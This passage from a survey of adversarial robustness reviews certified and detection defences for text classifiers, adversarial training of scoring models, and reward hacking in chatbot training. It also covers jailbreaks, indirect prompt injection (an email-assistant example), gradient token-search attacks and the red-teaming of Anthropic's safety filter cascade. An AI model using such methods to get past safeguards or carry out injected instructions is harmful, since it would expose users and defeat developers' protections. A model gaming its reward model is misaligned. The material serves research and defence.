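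| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise (a language model fills in the masks) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These radii are weaker guarantees than they seem. The formula includes a factor for how often a changed word alters the classifier's answer, and the proof requires its worst-case value over all texts. Wang and colleagues instead estimate this factor from the vote on the original text, which is valid only under an independence assumption that an attacker may violate. The proof also treats a copy as unchanged whenever the attacker's words are among those replaced. This is true for masks but not for synonyms, because a synonym depends on the word it replaces. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, and an attacker who edits the full text might change which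 words the language model keeps.

In a separate test on Vicuna, a smaller open model, CluCERT had a clean accuracy of 84.3% on AG News. The TextBugger and DeepWordBug attacks succeeded 29.8% and 26.9% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 47.1% and 42.6% against RanMASK. Both attacks ran with their default settings, so an attack designed for a randomised defence might succeed more often.

### Synonym certificates and paraphrase

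A certificate for word substitution covers only texts made by replacing words in the original with words from the list for each position. A certificate for "A clever and funny film" may cover "A smart and amusing movie", but it does not cover "You will laugh, and it never insults your intelligence", which expresses much the same opinion. Enlarging the synonym lists does not help, because word-for-word substitution cannot change the number of words in a text.

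RanMASK does not need a list, but its proof also assumes that the words stay in place. Text-CRS covers a bounded amount of insertion and reordering, but a paraphrase may change nearly every word. The rewritten claims in Bethany and colleagues' attack, for example, were longer than the originals, so no certificate for substitution alone would cover them.

An attacker may also use a synonym that is missing from the list. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences assume, often unrealistically, that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. But if the list is so broad that it includes "fast" and "slow" as synonyms, a certified classifier has to give the same label to a review of a "fast" computer and a review of a "slow" one.

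### Detecting altered texts

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to find attacked texts before they cause harm. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model whose training consisted of spotting words that another model had replaced. This is close to what a detector of synonym attacks has to do, so they use ELECTRA without further training:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each token, the probability that someone replaced it.
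2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier with the original and the masked text.
4. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

In one news item, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the classifier's label from "Sci/Tech" to "World". Masking the suspicious tokens restored the "Sci/Tech" label, with 96% confidence. Masking five unusual words in an ordinary text usually has little effect on its classification, because the rest of the text contains enough clues.

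Zhu and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted, all of which change whole words. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught 97.5% to 100% of attacked texts on AG News, 96.3% to 98.5% on IMDB and 97.6% to 100% on Yelp. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for many services. If 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, the detector catches about 98 of them but also flags 9,990 messages that are not attacks, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

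None of the four attacks was adapted to the detector. Zhu and colleagues assume that an attack usually stops just after it has changed the label, which leaves the altered text easy to push back to its original label. *The Odds are Odd*, an image defence, relied on a similar pattern and failed once attackers avoided it. An attacker could avoid the pattern here too, by continuing until the classifier is very confident or by spreading the changes over many more than five words. ELECTRA is public, so the attacker could also use it to reject any substitute word that it flags as suspicious.

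A simpler detector flags texts with high perplexity under the language model GPT-2. Its detection rate can depend heavily on the attack. On AG News, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 69.5% of TextFooler's texts but only 23.0% of BAE's. BAE chooses words that fit the context, but it was not designed to evade this detector.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) detects attacked texts by looking for instability inside the classifier. The detector masks 20 influential words one at a time and measures how far each masking moves the embedding of the whole text. The average movement was about twice as large for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. A small network learns to tell the two patterns apart. Training it requires labelled examples of attacked texts, and the best-performing version of the detector also needs the classifier's gradients.

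With that version, accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% across three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, on test sets that were half attacked and half ordinary. All five results below 85% were for BERT-Attack. The detector also transferred poorly from spelling attacks to BERT-Attack's substitutions. After training on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on DeepWordBug but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Tuck and Verma did not report a test against an attacker trying to evade the detector.

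### Correcting the input

Input correction is meant to undo the attack. A spelling checker can repair many character edits, but it won't change "grand" back to "great", because both are spelled correctly. SEM gives words with similar meanings the same code before the classifier reads them. In Bouri and colleagues' tests on IMDB, the BiLSTM with SEM had an accuracy of 86.8% on clean text and 61.9% under the PWWS attack. The attacker can still succeed with synonyms that SEM has not grouped together.

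Purification replaces suspicious content without a fixed table. *MaskPure* (2024) masks random words and uses a language model to fill the gaps, which may remove some of the attacker's words. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) has a large language model rewrite the whole text, so the defender doesn't have to specify what kinds of edits to look for. The paper reports that this improved classifiers' performance under attack by over 65%. Both methods can damage an ordinary text, such as by replacing an unusual but important word.

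Dang and Ma (2026), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, correct a text's embedding instead of its words. They train one model to learn the region where the sentence embeddings of ordinary texts lie. When an embedding falls outside this region, a second model moves it back along the shortest path. On three datasets and against several attacks, they report better robustness than earlier methods, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The method assumes that attacked texts have unusual embeddings, so the important test is an attack that searches for misclassified texts whose embeddings lie inside the ordinary region.

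Attackers defeated many purification defences for image classifiers by including the purifier in the attack. In text, a black-box attack does this automatically if it queries the purifier and classifier as one system, because it keeps only the substitutions that still work after purification. If the purifier is random, the attacker also has to repeat each query and average the results. Tests that reuse adversarial texts computed against the undefended classifier skip both steps and can make a purifier look much stronger than it is.

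### Which training transfers to other attacks

Most of these defences were designed for one kind of edit, and a real attacker can switch to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, tests how well adversarial training generalises. It studies models that score texts instead of labelling them. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, a reranker sorts the best matches more carefully, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one.

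The team trained each model against typing errors, HotFlip swaps, noise in the embeddings, or inserted text, or against all four combined. The table shows the success rates of attacks on reward models and, in brackets, the average number of edits. Each attack could make up to 512 edits, and failed attacks count as 512. An attack that inserts sentences succeeds if it raises the text's score at all.

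| Training | Typing errors | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
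| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

As in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to embeddings helped, but less than real edits did. Training on typing errors also made HotFlip attacks harder, even though generating the errors requires no gradients. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores had little effect, and it sometimes made rerankers less robust.

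Training against swaps did not reliably protect against inserted text. An inserted sentence raised a passage's score 21.1% of the time with an ordinary reranker and 23.0% of the time with one trained on typing errors, but only 0.2% of the time with one trained on insertions. The insertion-trained reranker was slightly easier than the ordinary one to fool with typing errors and swaps.

The combination usually gave the broadest protection, with little loss of performance on ordinary texts. The average effectiveness score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models. However, HotFlip swaps still fooled the combined retriever every time, though they needed an average of 24 edits instead of 16. Tamber and colleagues chose a large edit budget because smaller ones can make a model look safer than it is. But the attacks did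 not have to preserve meaning, so some "irrelevant" passages may have become relevant after enough swaps.

The reward models could also be tested against chatbot training, which works like an adaptive attack on them, though it was not designed as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training pushes the chatbot towards them, which researchers call reward hacking.

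Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with either an ordinary reward model or a robust one. They used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. The chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained one and lost 42.6%, and the rest were ties. When both were trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also drifted less from the original model.

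Both differences were statistically significant but small, and they measure reward hacking only indirectly. Nobody counted answers that exploited errors in the reward model, and the judge was a language model that may share some of those errors. If the robust reward models were harder to exploit, one would expect less drift and slightly better answers.

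## From edited texts to prompts

The chatbots that Tamber and colleagues trained follow instructions and write text of any length, rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels. This changes most parts of the threat model. Someone attacking a text classifier usually edits a text whose correct label is known, whereas someone attacking a chatbot may write anything, and there is usually no single correct response to compare the result with.

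### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model in an application receives one long text, which usually contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any documents or web pages that the application has fetched. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025) traces many attacks on generative AI to this arrangement. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions where the model should find only data. Attackers have exploited a similar weakness in databases for decades by typing database commands into web forms.

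The taxonomy separates attacks by who supplies the hostile text. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the model's user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with weapons. In a direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions that compete with the developer's more trusted ones. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections overlap, because a user may override the system prompt to get forbidden output.

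In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into something the model will read on a user's behalf. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The sender doesn't need access to the assistant, and the user, who would be the attacker in a direct attack, is often the victim. Attackers can also use injected instructions to block or slow down a service.

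| | Classifier evasion | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | The attacker | The attacker, as the model's user | A third party, through content that the model reads for a user |
| What the attacker may write | Usually an edited version of a given text | Anything, often over several messages | Anything that fits into the document, page or message |
| Is there a correct label? | Yes, normally that of the original text | No, many responses are acceptable, including a refusal | No, but the user's request shows what the model should be doing |
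| What counts as success | A wrong label | Output that the safeguards forbid | Output or an action that serves the attacker |
| How testers measure it | Compare two labels | Ask a person or another model to judge the response | Often, check whether the action took place |

The evasion column describes most research, but a spammer can also write any text that carries the advertisement. A jailbreaker has even more freedom and, in Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers, belongs in the same class as a phone thief, who can show the phone's camera anything to unlock it.

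Without an original text, there is no perturbation set, so the formal definition of robustness for classifiers does not apply. For a chat model M and a set F of forbidden outputs, the requirement would be that M(x) is not in F for any input x. This is hard to apply because nobody can list the members of F and x can be any text the model accepts.

A jailbreak can also succeed only partly, in that the attacker may get past the safeguards and still receive a poor answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by the AI company Anthropic about its own safeguards, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how two attacks affected the accuracy of the company's model Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

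### Token search against chat models

Like HotFlip, search attacks on chat models estimate the effect of every swap from one gradient, but they have a different objective. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its response in a way the attacker wants, usually by agreeing to the request, and the search swaps tokens in an added string to lower it. A string that works with many different requests is a universal trigger for a chat model. NIST names HotFlip as a forerunner of these techniques.

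HotFlip's rules for preserving meaning do not apply here because there is no original text to preserve. The resulting strings are usually gibberish, so a perplexity filter may detect them, although attackers can add low perplexity to the objective. The objective is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, since a response that begins with agreement can still end in a refusal or a useless answer.

Computing the gradient requires white-box access, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. However, NIST reports that universal triggers found on openly available models can transfer to closed ones, much as adversarial images transfer from a substitute model.

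### The argument that progress has stalled

In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. They warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Two of the four have broken many defences for image classifiers.

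Jailbreaks are hard to define, partly because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Early studies searched the response for certain phrases, and later ones used another language model to judge it. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. A model that repeats a harmful text on request has produced harmful output, but the attacker already had the text. Some studies let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. It would be pointless to study such attacks on an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

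These loose definitions make the problems harder to solve. Certified defences need a defined perturbation set, and nobody has proposed a useful one for jailbreaks. Developers instead train models on known attacks, perturb the models' internal representations during training, add external filters or randomly alter the input. Rando and colleagues say that none of these methods provides security that can be formally analysed or quantified.

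Attackers also have trouble with optimisation. Gradient attacks on images reliably find stronger adversarial inputs than people do, but Rando and colleagues describe the search over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random. They cite a 2024 study as evidence that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do, through role-play, long conversations and other approaches that are hard to express as a loss function. Automated attacks have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier automated ones, but the comparison included no human attackers, so it does not show whether people are still better.

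If the best attacks come from people, a defender cannot generate them in bulk for training or testing. A defence may then look strong only because no skilled attacker has spent enough time trying to break it.

Many of the automated judges used in evaluation count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful responses. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so tests also have to measure usefulness, which depends on what people want from the model. Companies update their models without notice, so other teams may be unable to repeat a test.

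Prompt injection fits the argument less well than jailbreaks do. Rando and colleagues list defining success among its difficulties, yet they also say the attacker's goal is often clear and testers can measure success directly, for example by checking whether the model sent an email. Testing is still difficult because a convincing test needs a realistic set of tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build, and because attackers often cannot see the intermediate steps they would need to improve an attack.

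### The case for optimism

Rando and colleagues set out four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented a jailbreak version of the ℓp ball, such as a limit on the length of an added string, but they mostly chose to study attackers who face no such limit. Real users do try to jailbreak chatbots, so a defence that stops many of them has practical value even if nobody can define harm exactly. This is a good answer to the complaint that the field has lost its way, but it doesn't address the complaint about measurement, since researchers can choose the right problem and still be unable to tell whether they are making progress.

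Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, whereas a chat model should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the prompt says. The chat model's defender can ignore the attacker's method and look only for the forbidden content. Rando and colleagues reply that such content can take many forms, and that an attacker may split a harmful request into questions that are harmless individually. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden content from the model's internal activity instead, but similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks.

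The third view is that a company does not need a perfect model if it adds enough other protections. Filters, monitoring and account bans each stop some attacks, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have clearly protected users, but they object that complicated and partly secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

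Many researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. The distinction matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack can do more damage. Better resistance to typical attacks still helps a company that mainly faces casual misuse.

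### Text classifiers as safeguards

Many of these protections are themselves text classifiers. A filter labels the user's prompt, the model's response or both as harmful or harmless. Because its set of labels is fixed, the measures used for other classifiers apply, including false alarms and attack success rate. An attacker has to find a prompt that both gets forbidden content from the chat model and evades the filter. NIST cautions that filters can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

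Anthropic's filters are among the best documented. They cover content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic text based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about such content. The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. To fix this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing it.

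This worked better but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to process every response. The final system therefore has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which has the same form as the spam filters of 2004 but takes the chat model's internal activations as inputs instead of words. The chat model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

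Suppose the separate language model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In an intermediate version, a filter using about a third as much compute read every exchange and passed 10% on to that model, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe passes on about 5.5%, for an average of 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

They also paid people to attack each version. Participants had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the questions, and as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on all eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

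| System | Computing cost, relative to the first version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and language-model filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

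For a month ending on January 1, 2026, the final system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of these may have been real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals was at most 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the original filters. The earlier figure was an increase of only 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the new paper's comparison, the first version refused 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement did not come from the new design. The reduction in cost is much clearer. The original filters added 23% to the cost of running the chat model. If the first version in the table added about as much, the final system adds less than 1%.

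Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If that system were exactly as vulnerable as the two language-model filters in sequence, the same number of attempts would find 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The cheaper final system is therefore probably not much worse than the two filters, but the test cannot show that it is safer.

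A failed search by paid participants does not rule out a universal jailbreak either. They found none for the two language-model filters used in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The experts' success supports Rando and colleagues' warning about worst-case security, while the low rate of vulnerabilities supports those who see progress against typical attackers. Anthropic published the design, costs and failures in enough detail for outsiders to examine its claims, though they can't rerun the tests on the same system.

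Filters of this kind have become important enough to delay products. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Anthropic had found that the filters did not meet the standard that more capable models require, which shows that a filter good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next. The passage does not name the kinds of misuse concerned, so the weapons filters may not be among those that fell short.

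### Cascades of models

Anthropic's filter is a cascade, a sequence of models in which one that needs little computation handles most inputs and passes the rest to one that needs more. Companies also use cascades to answer ordinary questions. A small language model writes an answer, a decision module estimates whether the answer is good enough, and the system uses a larger model only if it is not. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites an early system that cut costs by up to 98.3% compared with using one strong model, with only a small loss of quality.

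Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question and the large one 20, and the small model's answer is good enough for 80% of questions. The average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, a quarter of the cost of always using the large model. This saving depends on the decision module, which an attacker can exploit in two ways. One is to make it reject every answer from the small model, which raises the cost to 21 units per question, more than using the large model alone. The other is to make it accept a bad answer, so that the question never reaches the large model.

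Sun and colleagues built an attack that adds text to the input and targets a cascade's small model and decision module together. Attacking only one of them works less well, because the other may correct the error. They tested 33 cascades on nine datasets. In the worst cases, the attack lowered accuracy by 84.6%, raised the token cost by 148.9% and increased running time by 108.9%. These figures are a poor guide to its effect on the average cascade.

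They did not test safety filters like Anthropic's, but the same reasoning applies. An exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, however good that stage is. Anthropic reduces this risk by making the probe overcautious. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole refuses only 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 99 of every 100 exchanges it receives. Sending more traffic to the second stage would make misses rarer but save less compute.

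The two stages at least seem to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate language-model filter than two such filters' scores agreed with each other. When both stages read an exchange, fooling them is therefore harder for an attacker than fooling the same kind of filter twice.

### More computation at inference

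Cascades save computation at inference, when a trained model answers questions, but some defences deliberately use more. SmoothLLM, for example, adapts randomized smoothing to chat models by running several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the outputs. NIST notes that this multiplies the number of queries and may make the answers worse.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer another way to use computation. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made these models more robust to many text attacks and reduced the success rates of some towards zero. It helped much less with altered images. On a set of adversarial images made for other models, the attack success rate against OpenAI's o1-v fell only from 46% with little reasoning to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

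In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can reason about how to obey a security instruction only if it can still make sense of the attacked input. Extra computation at inference should therefore help most when the training data already contained something like the attack. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis.

They tested it on three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had an adversarially trained image encoder, and one had adversarial training throughout. Under attack, their average scores on four image tasks were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5. McDonald and colleagues then used projected gradient descent, with a limit of 16/255, to make each model produce a chosen sentence. They ran the attack with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the image, and recorded the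 attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the model is further from producing the sentence.

| Adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly helped the most robust model, made almost no difference to the second model and did not protect the first. Each figure averages only two runs, but the difference for the most robust model is much larger than the variation between its runs. When McDonald and colleagues repeated the security instruction in the prompt, a crude way to use more computation, the attacker needed many more steps to break a robust model. Less robust models also began to benefit when the attacker could change the image less.

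A larger reasoning model showed the same pattern. More reasoning added little robustness at first, but significantly more after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. This experiment is the most useful for developers because it changed the robustness of a single model instead of comparing models that differ in other ways.

The hypothesis could also explain why reasoning helps against many text jailbreaks, which are often written in ordinary language that resembles the training data. Gradient-based attacks produce inputs that look less like that data, and McDonald and colleagues note that reasoning helps less against these attacks. Their experiments mostly concern images, so they are weaker evidence about text, but they suggest that longer reasoning adds to adversarial training and cannot replace it.
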